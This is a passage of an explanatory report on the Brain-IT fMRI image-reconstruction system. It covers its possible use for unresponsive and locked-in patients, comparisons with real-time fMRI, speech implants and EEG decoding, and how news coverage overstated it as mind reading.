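The first two rows together give the widely reported figure of one in four, as 60 of the 241 patients who didn't visibly follow commands did so on a scan or EEG. *Can she hear me?*, a 2026 paper on what such patients may experience, gives "up to 1 in 4" for patients diagnosed as vegetative, but in the study of 241 patients, the figure for coma and vegetative state was one in five. The other patients in that study had already shown some sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes.

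These percentages are hard to generalise. The share of unresponsive patients with hidden command-following ranged from 2% to 45% between centres, which recruited different patients and used different tasks. It also varied with the test used, at 18% of patients tested only with fMRI, 13% of those tested only with EEG, and 46% of those tested with both. If each test had the same success rate in everyone and the two missed patients independently, using both would detect command-following in about 29% of patients. So the patients who had both tests probably differed from the rest, perhaps because of where they were treated.

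The tests also miss many people. Of the 112 patients who visibly followed commands at the bedside, only 43 (38%) did so on fMRI or EEG. Even some healthy volunteers fail. Bodien and colleagues think the tasks may be too demanding, since a patient has to understand the instruction, remember it and keep following it for several minutes. They also set strict criteria to avoid false positives.

Suppose 40 out of 100 unresponsive patients can follow commands, and a test detects 38% of those 40 and never gives a false positive. The test finds about 15 of them. Of the 85 patients who fail, 25 can still follow commands, so failing the test lowers the probability that a patient can follow commands only from 40% to 29%. A more sensitive test would be very useful, and a system like Brain-IT would have to provide that extra sensitivity.

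### What a reconstructed picture would add

Looking at photographs is less demanding than imagining tennis for minutes at a time, so a picture decoder might get a response from more patients, but that response would be weaker evidence of awareness. The command tests are convincing because a patient has to do something deliberately. Brain-IT needs only activity in the visual areas, and some of this activity occurs without awareness.

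John-Dylan Haynes and Geraint Rees showed in 2005 that the visual cortex can carry information about an image that a person doesn't consciously see. They flashed striped patterns at healthy volunteers and masked them so that the volunteers couldn't tell which way the stripes ran. A classifier could still predict the direction from activity in the first visual area. Brain-IT's low-level branch relies on similar information about edges and layout. A good reconstruction of a photograph would therefore show that visual information had reached a patient's cortex, but not that the patient consciously saw the photograph.

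Recognisable content in a reconstruction would be stronger evidence of consciousness, since it depends on later visual areas, but it still wouldn't prove that the patient was conscious. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* separates patients who follow commands in the scanner from those whose brains process language without evidence of conscious processing. A patient's brain might also process a picture without the patient consciously seeing it.

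The image generator could also hide gaps in a patient's sight. If a patient had lost the left half of their visual field to a stroke, the generator could fill in that half with plausible scenery. Relatives who saw the picture might easily believe the patient had seen all of it. A doctor who wants to know whether the visual cortex works would do better with a simpler measurement, such as its response to flickering patterns in different parts of the visual field.

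This could still be useful to know, because several bedside signs of awareness depend on sight. A blind patient can't follow an object with their eyes, however alert they are.

A picture decoder could provide stronger evidence if the patient had to choose what to attend to. Researchers could overlay two photographs, such as a dog and a bus, and ask the patient to concentrate on one of them. Both photographs would stay visible, so if the decoded features consistently shifted towards the requested one, that would indicate that the patient had understood and obeyed. Someone who wasn't following the instruction would get 15 or more of 20 trials right only about 2% of the time. Researchers have already used selective attention to sights and sounds in this way, according to *The dissociation between command following and communication in disorders of consciousness* (2015). Brain-IT's predicted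 features might make the method more sensitive, though nobody has tried it. The test wouldn't need the image generator, because researchers would only have to compare the predicted features with those of the two photographs.

### Seeing is not the same as saying

Doctors already know that a locked-in patient is aware, but the patient has difficulty communicating. Reconstructing what the patient is looking at doesn't solve this problem. If a nurse shows the patient a photograph of a glass of water and Brain-IT reproduces it, the nurse still doesn't know whether the patient is thirsty.

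To send a message, the patient would have to control the picture by attending to one of several images or by imagining one. Imagined images are much harder to decode than viewed ones. Even answering yes or no is harder than following a command, because the patient has to understand the question, find the answer and remember which mental task stands for it. In the 2010 study, only one of the five patients who could follow commands is reported to have answered questions.

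Many locked-in people can still move their eyes, and Science-Based Medicine describes eye-tracking systems that let them slowly spell out messages. Someone who can control their gaze well enough to look steadily at Brain-IT's photographs could probably use one of these systems at home, without a scanner. A picture decoder would matter most to people who have also lost their eye movements, but they are the least able to look at photographs in the usual way.

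### Why patients are harder to scan

Brain-IT was trained on scans of people who kept their eyes open and fixed on the centre of the screen. Patients in a coma have their eyes closed. Patients in a vegetative state may have their eyes open, but their gaze wanders, so the part of the cortex that responds to the photograph changes. An eye tracker inside the scanner could identify the worst trials, but discarding them would leave less data.

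The hour of training scans is also difficult for patients with disorders of consciousness, who often drift in and out of wakefulness. If a patient slept through a third of the photographs, a third of the training examples would pair a photograph with unrelated brain activity. Movement is another difficulty, and some patients can't be scanned because they have metal implants or can't lie flat. The centres in the 2024 study excluded such patients from fMRI.

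Brain-IT has to learn a patient's brain responses before it can reconstruct images. If it failed to do so and produced a meaningless picture, doctors couldn't conclude that the patient was unaware, because the patient might have been asleep, blind, moving or looking elsewhere.

Brain injuries can also displace or destroy tissue. When tissue is displaced, Brain-IT's functional clusters might give it an advantage over systems that rely on anatomy. If a swelling pushed a face-responsive area a centimetre to one side, the encoder could in principle still identify it. Destroyed tissue gives no signal, however, and after a stroke the blood response can be slow or weak even where nerve cells survive. The standard response curves would then give wrong estimates of activity. Brain-IT has also learned about voxels only from healthy people aged 19 to 32, while a quarter of the patients in the 2024 study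 were over 55 when they were injured.

Cost and access limit even the established tests. Bodien and colleagues write that only a few academic medical centres have the staff and equipment to look for hidden command-following. Moving a patient from intensive care to a scanner takes staff and carries risks, which is one reason researchers are interested in portable EEG.

### Reconstruction within seconds

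A tool for communication also has to be fast. Most reconstruction studies process scans long after the session ends, using data from all of it. *Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI* (Iyer, Tu and colleagues, 2026) adapts MindEye2 to work while the person is still in the scanner.

The group, based mainly at Princeton University, removed MindEye2's blurry-picture branch and its refinement step. They also shortened the common list of numbers into which it converts each person's scan, from 4,096 to 1,024. They started from a model trained on seven NSD participants and adapted it to Rishab Iyer, the paper's first author and a healthy 23-year-old, using about an hour of his scans. In a second session, the system displayed reconstructions soon after he viewed the photographs. The published scores come from replaying the recorded data through different versions of the analysis.

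The fast version produces a picture about 15 seconds after the photograph appears. For nearly eight of those seconds, the system is waiting for the blood response to build up. Drawing the picture takes 4.6 seconds, and correcting for head movement and estimating each voxel's response take up most of the rest. If the system only has to pick the photograph from a set of candidates, it needs about ten seconds.

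| Analysis | Delay | Right photograph picked from 50 | Two-way identification, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 15 seconds | 36% | 62.9% |
| Slow | 36 seconds | 58% | 63.7% |
| At the end of each five-minute run | 2.7 minutes on average | 66% | 65.0% |
| Offline, one viewing | about a day | 76% | 72.1% |
| Offline, average of three viewings | about a day | 90% | 75.4% |

The system picked the right photograph 36% of the time after a single viewing, a good result given that guessing would be right 2% of the time. With only two candidates, the fast version was right 90.6% of the time. The reconstructed pictures did much less well, scoring not far above the 50% expected from guessing in two-way comparisons. Waiting longer helped the system pick the right photograph but hardly improved the pictures. For communication, choosing from a menu therefore looks more promising than reconstructing pictures.

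The researchers repeated the analysis on NSD participant 1 and again found that longer delays gave better results. But the picking scores they list for that person's three real-time versions (36%, 58% and 66%) are identical to Iyer's, and so are the scores for a reversed version of the test. This looks like a copying error, so the reconstruction scores, which differ, are better evidence of the replication.

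The study's results are also encouraging for access because it used a 3-tesla scanner, which tens of thousands of hospitals and universities have, although the model was trained on 7-tesla data. Iyer and colleagues mention Brain-IT as a system that adapts better with little data, and suggest that newer decoders could replace MindEye2 in their setup. Brain-IT's semantic branch would be easier to use than its low-level branch, which runs 2,000 rounds of adjustment for every picture and would add to the delay.

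The researchers' main clinical interest is neurofeedback, in which people see a measure of their own brain activity and learn to change it. A delay of 10 to 30 seconds is acceptable, since people have learned from feedback that took 20 to 40 seconds to arrive. d'Oleire Uquillas, in *Reading Minds (Almost)*, a Princeton blog post on the study, suggests that reconstructions might one day reveal how people with depression perceive emotional images. The researchers are more cautious. They write that the field is far from being able to use reconstructions to learn how a person interprets an image, and they warn against reading them that way.

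### What speech implants already do

Surgeons can place electrodes in or on the parts of the brain that control speech. The electrodes pick up electrical activity within milliseconds, and a computer converts it to words as the person tries to speak. Brown University's *Brain-computer interface allows man with ALS to ‘speak’ again* (2024) describes a man whose implant reached 99.6% accuracy with a 50-word vocabulary after 30 minutes of training. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, accuracy was 90.2% after a further 1.4 hours of training and later settled at 97.5%. He averaged 31.6 words a minute, according to *A Lost Voice Regained*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI.

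Implants improved further in 2025. Kaylo Littlejohn and colleagues described one that voiced a paralysed woman's attempted speech at about 47 words a minute, with a delay of around a second. A Stanford University team decoded words that people only imagined saying. Ratopati's *AI Advances Bring Scientists Closer to Decoding Human Thoughts and Visual Experiences* reports that the four participants were a 52-year-old woman paralysed by a stroke 19 years earlier and three people with ALS. Accuracy was lower than for attempted speech, at best around 74% with a large vocabulary, but trying to speak can be slow and tiring for someone who is paralysed. Scientific American's *New Brain Device Is First to Read Out Inner Speech* reports that one participant was thrilled at the prospect of being able to interrupt a conversation.

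At ten seconds a choice, the Princeton system could choose from a menu of 50 pictures six times a minute and get about two choices right. Even that assumes it could identify a picture the user was attending to or imagining as reliably as one the user was viewing on a screen. By comparison, the implant in the man with ALS produced about 30 correct words a minute, and he could say whatever he wanted.

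Implants require brain surgery, the device that Brown describes is still investigational, and only a small number of people have received speech implants. Speech implants also require users to form words, at least in their head, which rules out some people whose injuries have damaged language itself. A different kind of fMRI decoder may be more relevant for them. A group at the University of Texas at Austin has a decoder that turns brain activity into a running text of the story a person is following, and can adapt it to someone new using silent films. UT Austin's *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia* reports that the researchers are working with a specialist in aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, to test it with patients. No comparable collaboration appears to have been announced for Brain-IT.

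An implant is rarely an option for patients who don't respond at all, because they can't consent to surgery or show that they could use the device. But an fMRI or EEG command test can identify some patients for whom it would be worth looking for a way to communicate.

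## Could it work with EEG instead of a scanner?

Brain-IT needs fMRI recordings, which require a person to lie still in a scanner that costs millions of dollars. EEG records from electrodes on the scalp, and its equipment fits on a bedside table. As of early December 2026, the Weizmann team doesn't appear to have published any EEG results. Other groups have, and their best systems can usually identify which of 200 pictures a person saw if the person viewed it many times. Recovering a picture's layout and detail is much harder.

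### What EEG records

When nerve cells receive signals, small currents flow along them. One cell's current is far too weak to measure from outside the head, but many thousands of neighbouring cells together can produce a few millionths of a volt at the scalp. This voltage reaches the electrodes almost instantly, so EEG can follow brain activity from one millisecond to the next. fMRI measures a response in the blood that takes several seconds.

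The skull conducts electricity poorly, and the currents spread out on their way through it. Each electrode therefore picks up a mixture of activity from several square centimetres of cortex or more, an area that would hold a couple of hundred NSD voxels. Suppose two patches of cortex, A and B, lie under two electrodes, and each electrode picks up more from the nearer patch:

electrode 1 = 0.6A + 0.4B

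electrode 2 = 0.4A + 0.6B

Solving these equations gives A = 3 × electrode 1 − 2 × electrode 2. With perfect readings, this recovers A exactly. But if the electrodes have independent noise of equal size, the noise in the answer is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6, times the noise in a single reading. Patches closer together mix more evenly and are even harder to separate.

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields of the same currents. The skull hardly distorts these fields, so MEG can locate activity more precisely than EEG. However, most MEG machines are as bulky and expensive as an MRI scanner and need a magnetically shielded room.

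Researchers who decode pictures from EEG and MEG mostly use two public datasets, THINGS-EEG and THINGS-MEG, for which people viewed photographs of objects. The spatial detail in this comparison with the NSD is approximate:

| | fMRI (NSD) | MEG (THINGS-MEG) | EEG (THINGS-EEG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | blood oxygen | magnetic fields | voltage on the scalp |
| Channels | about 40,000 voxels in Brain-IT | 271 sensors | 63 electrodes |
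| Measurements per second | 0.6 | over 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Spatial detail | 2 millimetres | about a centimetre | a few centimetres |
| Portable | no | mostly no | yes |

Nautilus' *Using Brain Waves to Translate Thoughts into Pictures* puts the price of EEG equipment in the low hundreds or thousands of dollars. Laboratory systems with 64 electrodes usually cost more, but still far less than a scanner.

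### What the Weizmann team has said

All the tests in the Brain-IT paper use fMRI. In their discussion, Beliy and colleagues suggest that the system's ability to adapt may make it suitable for "more diverse neural signals and datasets". That could include EEG, but they don't say so. Their encoder has worked with several scanners and datasets, all of them fMRI.

The idea of using Brain-IT with EEG seems to come from people who worry about it. In October 2026, the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il reported that neuroethics experts see a risk to private data if someone adapts the technology to portable EEG headsets. The article does not report that the team plans to do this. The team could try EEG without recording anyone, since the THINGS-EEG dataset is public.

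### Which parts of Brain-IT could carry over

The image generator would be the easiest part to keep, because it takes CLIP features as input, whatever kind of recording they were predicted from. EEG systems already use similar generators. *SPSC* (2026), for example, uses a faster version of SDXL with an add-on that lets image features guide it. But Brain-IT's joint training would need repeating, because the generator has adjusted to the mistakes BIT makes with fMRI.

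BIT's design could also carry over to EEG, though its weights would need retraining. BIT accepts any number of inputs, so an EEG version could replace the voxels with pairs of an electrode and a time point, each with its own embedding. Researchers usually reduce THINGS-EEG to 250 measurements a second, so one second of data from 63 electrodes comes to 15,750 numbers, about as many as the 15,000 voxels BIT samples for each training example. Many of these numbers would be nearly redundant, because the voltage changes little in the four milliseconds between measurements.

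Timing could make up for some of the missing spatial detail. The visual cortex starts responding to edges and contrast within about a tenth of a second, while information about the kind of object builds up slightly later. The same electrode could therefore give BIT information first about edges and then about content.

The functional clusters would be hard to replace. Brain-IT has 128, so 63 electrodes would provide fewer than one per cluster. Each electrode also mixes signals from places with different functions. In the primary visual cortex, the cells for the upper and lower halves of the picture lie largely on opposite walls of the same fold, so their currents run in roughly opposite directions and partly cancel at the scalp. Brain-IT's low-level branch, which predicts thousands of local features, would probably be affected most.

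Researchers can estimate where in the cortex a scalp signal came from, as they do in *Adaptive Cortically Constrained EEG-Vision Alignment for Zero-Shot Brain-to-Image Retrieval* (2026). In general, the problem is to find the activity s in thousands of places from the readings v:

v = L·s + noise

The matrix L describes how strongly each place affects each electrode. With 63 readings and thousands of unknowns, many patterns of activity fit equally well, so the software needs a rule for choosing one, such as taking the weakest pattern that explains the readings. The output looks like a set of voxels, but at any moment all of its values are combinations of the same 63 readings.

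The embeddings might also be less stable. A voxel covers nearly the same piece of tissue in every session because software aligns the scans. An EEG cap can sit a centimetre further forward the next day, which changes the mixture of signals each electrode picks up.

To generate its extra training data, an EEG version of Brain-IT would need an encoder that predicts EEG. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists built an AI called "Concept2Brain" that simulates human brain waves* that one group has built an open-access model that predicts EEG responses to photographs or text. To fully replace the Weizmann encoder, such a model would have to predict a particular person's responses.

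### The block-design error

Some early EEG results looked much better than they were. In 2017, Concetto Spampinato and colleagues published a dataset in which people viewed pictures from 40 categories, one category at a time, in continuous blocks of about 25 seconds. Classifiers trained on some recordings from these blocks and tested on others identified the category more than 80% of the time.

EEG signals drift as the gel under the electrodes dries, the skin sweats and the person gets drowsy. Suppose an electrode's average voltage is 10 units while someone looks at dogs and has drifted to 12 by the time they look at pianos. A classifier can learn to label 10 as "dog" and 12 as "piano", even though the difference reflects only when each recording was made. It will then label a test recording from the dog block correctly even if the person had closed their eyes.

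In *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments* (2021), Ren Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with the categories in random order, and accuracy fell to about chance. The problem also affected reconstruction, since a generator can draw a convincing piano even if the classifier identified the category "piano" from the drift. In *Image Classification and Reconstruction from Low-Density EEG*, an MIT Media Lab project, Guenther and Kosmyna also warn that several EEG studies relied on artefacts instead of responses to the pictures.

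THINGS-EEG, which Alessandro Gifford and colleagues published in 2022, avoids the error in two ways. According to *Neuroscience-inspired Staged Representation Learning with Disentangled Coarse- and Fine-Grained Semantics* (2026), the training pictures appeared in random order, so no category had its own stretch of time. A decoder also can't have learned when the test objects appeared, because the 200 test pictures show kinds of object that are absent from the training set.

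Another simple check is to run the decoder on the signal recorded just before each picture appears. If the pictures are shown in random order, any success there would have to come from something other than the picture.

### Picking the right picture

For THINGS-EEG, ten people saw about five pictures a second while doing a simple task to stay attentive. The training set has ten pictures of each of 1,654 kinds of object, and each person saw every picture four times, for a total of 66,160 viewings per person. The test set has one picture of each of 200 other kinds of object, and each person saw every picture 80 times.

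The usual test is retrieval, in which the decoder has to pick the right picture from these 200. Guessing would be right 0.5% of the time. DTHA, introduced in November 2026 in *Complementarity-Driven Dual-Teacher Hierarchical Alignment for Zero-Shot EEG-to-Image Retrieval*, appears to have the highest published score. Each decoder in this table was trained and tested on the same person. The figures for BraVL, an older system, are from *Learning Brain Representation with Hierarchical Visual Embeddings* (2026).

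| System | Recording | Right picture ranked first of 200 | Right picture in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| BraVL | EEG | 5.8% | 17.5% |
| DTHA | EEG | 92.4% | 99.5% |
| NICE | MEG | 12.8% | 36.0% |
| LVBP | MEG | 46.8% | 76.4% |
| DTHA | MEG | 64.4% | 86.8% |

DTHA's EEG score is 12.4 points higher than the previous best. It is also far above Brain-IT's 39.3%, but Brain-IT's test was much harder because its reconstruction had to match the right photograph out of 1,000, and many of the NSD's photographs show similar scenes. Each of the 200 THINGS pictures shows a different kind of object, so a decoder that recognised only the kind of object could in principle get every answer right on the THINGS test. To test for finer detail, the developers of the staged-learning method added more pictures of each of the 200 objects.

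EEG scores higher than MEG here partly because people saw each picture more times in the EEG data. They saw each training picture 4 times and each test picture 80 times, compared with once and 12 times in THINGS-MEG. MEG did much better than EEG at decoding what people were typing in *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity* (Levy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), with 29% of characters wrong compared with 65%.

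### Reconstructing the picture

University of Toronto researchers reconstructed faces from EEG in 2018, and the university's *New technique developed at U of T uses EEG* describes these as the first reconstructions from EEG. Faces are easier to reconstruct than everyday scenes because they all have the same basic layout.

Guenther, Kosmyna and Maes (2024), in *Image classification and reconstruction from low-density EEG*, used a portable device with only eight electrodes and designed a new experiment to avoid the earlier flaws. Their classifier identified which of 20 categories a person was looking at 34.4% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. They then connected it to a diffusion model, and an image-recognition network choosing among 50 categories put the reconstructions in the right one 35.3% of the time. The two figures come from different tests, but they are about what one would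 expect if the classifier recognised the category and the diffusion model drew an example of it.

Students at the Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey had a similar experience. They could identify an image's category fairly well, but one of them told Nautilus that EEG data lacked the fine detail needed to reconstruct the image directly.

In *Brain decoding* (2024), Yohann Benchetrit, Hubert Banville and Jean-Rémi King at Meta tried the same approach on MEG and fMRI. They could recover much of a picture's content from MEG, but recovered edges, colours and layout better from 7-tesla fMRI. This suggests that Brain-IT would lose more detail than content if it switched to another kind of recording, even MEG, which is sharper than EEG.

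Researchers are trying to make better use of the generator in newer systems. *Beyond Alignment* (2026) proposes supervising the generator itself for EEG and MEG, an idea related to Brain-IT's joint training. Better training can reduce errors caused by a poor match between decoder and generator, but it can't restore spatial detail that never reached the electrodes.

### Averages and single recordings

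The EEG scores on the THINGS data depend heavily on repetition. Researchers average a person's 80 recordings for each test picture, which cuts random noise to about a ninth. Suppose the picture accounts for 2% of the variation in a single recording. In an average of n recordings, its share is

share = 0.02n / (0.02n + 0.98)

This comes to 8% for four recordings and 62% for 80.

Averaging also helps with overlapping responses. At five pictures a second, a one-second recording includes responses to several other pictures. The order is random, so these responses differ from one viewing to the next and largely cancel out in the average.

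A recording of a single viewing is much harder to decode. For *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (2021), Hamad Ahmed and colleagues collected a very large set of recordings from one person, who saw the pictures in random order. Their classifiers were only marginally better than chance at identifying a picture's category from a single viewing. Decoders have improved since then, but a score based on 80 viewings doesn't measure how well they work with one.

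Eighty viewings at the THINGS-EEG pace take 16 seconds, about as long as the Princeton group's fast fMRI system takes to produce a picture. Repeating an image is therefore practical when an experimenter controls the screen, but it wouldn't help with something a person glances at only once.

### Results on a new person

DTHA's 92.4% comes from decoders trained on several hours of EEG from the person they were tested on. To test a decoder on a new person, researchers train it on nine of the ten participants and test it on the tenth, as in *Structured Visual Target Learning For Cross-Subject eeg-to-image retrieval* (2026). Accuracy has generally been much lower in these tests, partly because the same brain activity reaches different electrodes in different people.

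SPSC reconstructs pictures from the EEG of a person it wasn't trained on. However, its main comparison with other systems uses only participant 8, and scores vary widely between people. In THINGS-MEG, for instance, DTHA's retrieval accuracy ranged from 39.8% to 90.2% across the four participants, even though it had trained on each of them.

A little data from the new person can help, as it does with Brain-IT. The company Alljoined trained its ENIGMA system on several people and then fitted it to new ones. Alljoined's *Toward accessible, real-time brain decoding* (2026) reports that pictures with recognisable content begin to appear after about 15 minutes of EEG from a new user. At the pace of THINGS-EEG, that would be about 4,500 viewings, while 15 minutes of an NSD session covers fewer than 200. However, the EEG from each viewing contains much less information about the picture than an fMRI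 scan does.

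## Did the headlines describe it correctly?

Most of the coverage correctly reported that Brain-IT uses a brain scan to reconstruct a picture the person was looking at. The worst errors were in headlines, several of which claimed that it produces pictures of thoughts or memories. Some articles also got details wrong, such as who scanned the participants and what takes an hour.

### How the story spread

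Beliy and colleagues described their work precisely to other scientists. Their abstract begins "Reconstructing images seen by people", and their conference poster is headed "Reconstruction of seen images from fMRI".

Irani's group and the Weizmann Institute also used the phrase "mind reading", well before the press applied it to Brain-IT. Irani (2024) gave a talk at the institute called *Reading Minds & Machines*, and the group has a research project named MindReading. When the institute publicised Brain-IT, it called the system "a 'mind-reading' AI model", according to Jeffay's article in the Jewish Chronicle of 16 September 2026. The institute did add that the model works from the brain activity of a person viewing a scene.

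MIT Technology Review covered Brain-IT on 1 October. Corky (2026) reproduced the magazine's headline in *An AI 'Mind-Reading' Tool*, a post on the discussion site Drudge Retort. The headline put "mind-reading" in quotation marks and made clear that the tool reconstructs "what you're looking at". The line below it made a bolder claim, that scientists hope to reconstruct inner thoughts, mental images or even dreams.

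Over the next ten days, the story appeared in Russian, German, Malayalam, Hungarian, Slovenian, Chinese and Hebrew. Many outlets were repeating one another. Mark (2026), in *The computer that can read your mind*, reposted the opening of the MIT Technology Review article on Investment Watch Blog. The Hungarian site PCWPlus.hu credited its story to another technology site, Notebookcheck. The number of articles is therefore a poor guide to how many journalists had looked at the research. Live Science's *This AI finds patterns in visual brain activity*, which included an explanation from Beliy, followed on 13 November, more than a year after the paper became public.

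### Thoughts, memories and dreams

The technology site Futurism introduced Landymore's *New AI Can Figure Out What You're Thinking About From a Brain Scan* (2026) with a summary about an image "you're picturing in your head". The page title of an article in the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi referred to reconstructing "Images from Thoughts". In Slovenia, Monitor published *Umetna inteligenca bere misli in riše slike iz možganov* ("Artificial intelligence reads thoughts and draws pictures from the brain"). In Hungary, PCWPlus.hu's *„Gondolatolvasó” AI-t dolgoztak ki kutatók, ami rekonstruálja az emlékképeinket* described an AI that reconstructs "our memory images".

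All four headlines are wrong, because the photographs were on the screen during the scans. The participants' memory task may have confused some readers of the research, but they only had to recognise photographs, not picture them.

Suppose a participant looks at a photograph of a beach while worrying about an argument at work. The correct output for Brain-IT is a beach. The photograph is also the target during training, so the model learns to ignore brain activity that reflects the argument as noise. Even if Brain-IT earned a perfect score by recovering every photograph, we wouldn't know whether it could recover a thought.

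The Hungarian article contradicts its own headline. Its author, Gáspár Simonyi, wrote that the participants were looking at the pictures and that Brain-IT does not read thoughts.

Other outlets stated the claim correctly in their headlines. The Russian technology site iXBT described an improved reconstruction of images a person had seen, and NEWSru.co.il described a model that recognises what a person sees. The Chinese outlet Jiemian put "mind reading" in quotation marks, then specified that people had viewed the images.

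Jeffay also told readers that Brain-IT "has not been shown to reconstruct dreams or arbitrary thoughts". The most careful article was by Avi Blizovsky (בליזובסקי) on the Israeli science site Hayadan. He writes that the results don't show Brain-IT can read free thoughts, intentions or dreams. He answers the question "Is this mind reading?" by explaining that the study covers only pictures people viewed under experimental conditions.

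Coverage often mentioned dreams because Irani had. In *«Sehr beeindruckend»*, on the Swiss site watson, Diemer (2026) wrote that the developers want to use the system to make dreams visible. This presents a distant possibility as the project's purpose. In the passage that Mark reposted, Irani mainly hopes to learn how the brain works, and the tool "could perhaps" help locked-in people communicate or let scientists recreate dreams. The best-known experiment on dream content only distinguished between categories and produced no pictures.

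### What takes an hour

PetaPixel, a photography site, called Brain-IT the "fastest-ever" mind-reading model. A 2026 summary of that story on gen-ai.news, *Fastest-Ever ‘Mind Reading’ AI Model Can Reconstruct Images From Your Brain*, attributes the phrase "the fastest turnaround yet" to researchers and presents reconstruction speed as the main advance. Monitor also wrote that Brain-IT completes the whole reconstruction much faster than older models.

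The hour in these claims is the amount of scan data that Brain-IT needs to adapt to a new person, not the time it then takes to turn a scan into a picture. Beliy and colleagues compare Brain-IT with other systems on accuracy and the amount of training data.

Brain-IT is unlikely to hold a speed record anyway, because it has to train a new network for every coarse picture. D'Oleire Uquillas described a system that the Princeton group designed for speed, though its pictures are much less accurate than Brain-IT's.

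Blizovsky avoided a related misunderstanding by pointing out that an hour of scans isn't enough to build the whole system. Irani told the press that every other model requires dozens of hours of scans from a new person. That claim was too strong, since Scotti, Tripathy and colleagues had already presented one-hour results for MindEye2 in 2024.

### Whose scans, and what the model saw

The scans came from the public Natural Scenes Dataset, but Jeffay wrote that the Weizmann team showed participants pictures including a surfer, a clock tower and a giraffe while they lay in an MRI scanner. Blizovsky got the source right. Despite its headline, Monitor did too, reporting that the researchers had used a collection of more than 70,000 images shown to eight people.

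This error makes the evidence look broader than it is. Irani's group has reported no test of the method on volunteers it recruited and scanned on its own equipment, but a reader of the Jewish Chronicle could reasonably assume that the group had run such a test and found that the method worked.

Simonyi made a different mistake in the Hungarian article, writing that the AI saw neither the original pictures nor the original brain recordings during training. It couldn't have learned anything that way. The researchers held back only the test photographs and their corresponding scans.

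Both Monitor and Blizovsky presented the number 128 as a discovery. Monitor said the research had revealed 128 functional regions for processing images, and Blizovsky, attributing the claim to the team, said the encoder had identified 128 functional groups. But the researchers chose this number, and other values worked about as well. Monitor's word "regions" is also misleading, because a functional cluster needn't be in one place. The visual cortex may well have a natural number of functional divisions, but we can't learn it from this research.

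Live Science and the text that Mark reposted both contain a smaller inaccuracy. They say Brain-IT can also predict brain activity from a picture, but the group's separate encoder does this.

### How accurate is "remarkable"?

Most writers praised the accuracy of the pictures. Jeffay called it "remarkable", and Live Science called it "eerie". Both words are subjective but defensible, because for 39% of participant 1's reconstructions, the right photograph was the best match out of 1,000.

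Investment Watch Blog was wrong to claim in its headline that Brain-IT recreates "exactly" what a person is looking at. "Near-perfect" would also be too strong, because 61% of the reconstructions matched a wrong photograph better than the one the person saw.

The pictures in the articles probably did more than any adjective to make Brain-IT look accurate. The Jewish Chronicle described nine examples. Of nine reconstructions drawn at random from participant 1's, three or four on average would match their own photograph better than they matched any of the other 999. Newspapers naturally prefer the good reconstructions. Rachel Courtland, who shared the MIT Technology Review article on Bluesky, was very impressed by the reconstructions but added that the sample "does not include the failures", according to Corky's copy of the post. The paper's appendix does show failures.

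Some descriptions also left out the image generator. Diemer's headline described the AI as reconstructing images "directly from the brain", and the institute described it as working "based solely on" brain activity. "Solely" is true in the narrow sense that the scan is the only information Brain-IT receives about a particular photograph, but some of the convincing detail comes from the image generator. Jeffay explained this well, telling readers that the result is "not a photograph being pulled out of the brain" but a new picture generated to fit clues from the scan.

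### What outside scientists said

Judy Illes, a neuroethicist and professor of neurology at the University of British Columbia, called the work "magnificent". In the passage that Mark reposted, she was especially enthusiastic about using the approach to help people with neurological conditions.

Tommy Sprague, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, thought the results seemed "very impressive" but was more worried about where they might lead. In the comment that Corky copied from MIT Technology Review, Sprague warned that 150 years of science fiction could come true if there were a way to extract what people are thinking without their noticing. Sprague wasn't claiming that Brain-IT can do this. The German headline *«Sehr beeindruckend»* means "very impressive" and probably comes from the same comment, in which case it left out the warning.

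Neither scientist is quoted on how much of a reconstruction comes from the image generator, or on how similar the training and test photographs are. These are the main scientific doubts about such systems, and readers would have learned more from a comment by someone who had studied these problems, such as Shirakawa or Kamitani.

### Is "mind reading" a fair term?

The term "mind reading" is accurate in the sense that seeing is something the mind does, and a decoder infers part of what a person saw without the person having to describe it. Researchers also use the term. Scotti and colleagues wrote of "mind-reading applications" on their poster for MindEye2, and several competing systems have "mind" in their names.

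In Irani's talk, "reading" seems to have a modest meaning. The "machines" in its title were artificial neural networks, and reading them meant using their internal numbers to recover the pictures they had trained on. This does not imply that the networks had private thoughts. Reading a brain, in the same sense, means using the numbers in a scan to recover a picture.

Most people, though, think a mind reader finds out what someone believes, wants or is hiding. In one of the first replies to Corky's post on the Drudge Retort, a reader asked whether the tool would be used in forced confessions. Brain-IT could not help with that, because it only reconstructs the image a suspect is looking at, which the interrogator could already see.

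"Brain reading" would be a more accurate term than "mind reading", because a decoder can succeed even when the person was never conscious of what it decodes. Haynes and Rees showed this in an experiment with masked stripes.

Scientists raised similar objections to earlier decoders. "I don't think we're mind reading," Shailee Jain, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Scientific American in *AI Can Re-create What You See from a Brain Scan*, which covered a system described in a December 2022 preprint. Jain thought the technology was nowhere near being useful to patients or to people with bad intentions, but was improving day by day. Umut Güçlü of Radboud University in the Netherlands proposed the term "mind skimming" for an earlier Japanese system, according to Futurism's *What Are YOU Looking At?*. That headline described its subject better than the one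 Futurism gave Brain-IT. *Reading Minds*, a 2010 BrainFacts article, described decoding as offering "limited, but captivating, glimpses" of what people perceive.

Martha Farah, who directed the Center for Neuroscience and Society at the University of Pennsylvania, doubted that this kind of research would ever lead to mind reading. Commenting on a study that mapped where the brain represents the meanings of words, she welcomed the finding that the maps were similar across people, because a decoder wouldn't have to be built from scratch for each new brain. Brain-IT now uses a similar regularity in vision. But in the Dana Foundation's *fmri still not a mind reader*, Farah compared the hope of decoding complex thought this way to climbing a tree to get to the moon, because the method makes progress for a while but can't go all the way.

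Farah's argument has held up only in part. Surgical implants can now pick up some words that people only imagine saying, but the comparison still looks apt for pictures and fMRI. MindEye2 did very well with photographs that people were looking at but failed with shapes that they imagined. Brain-IT's better scores on viewed photographs may therefore not bring researchers much closer to reconstructing thoughts.

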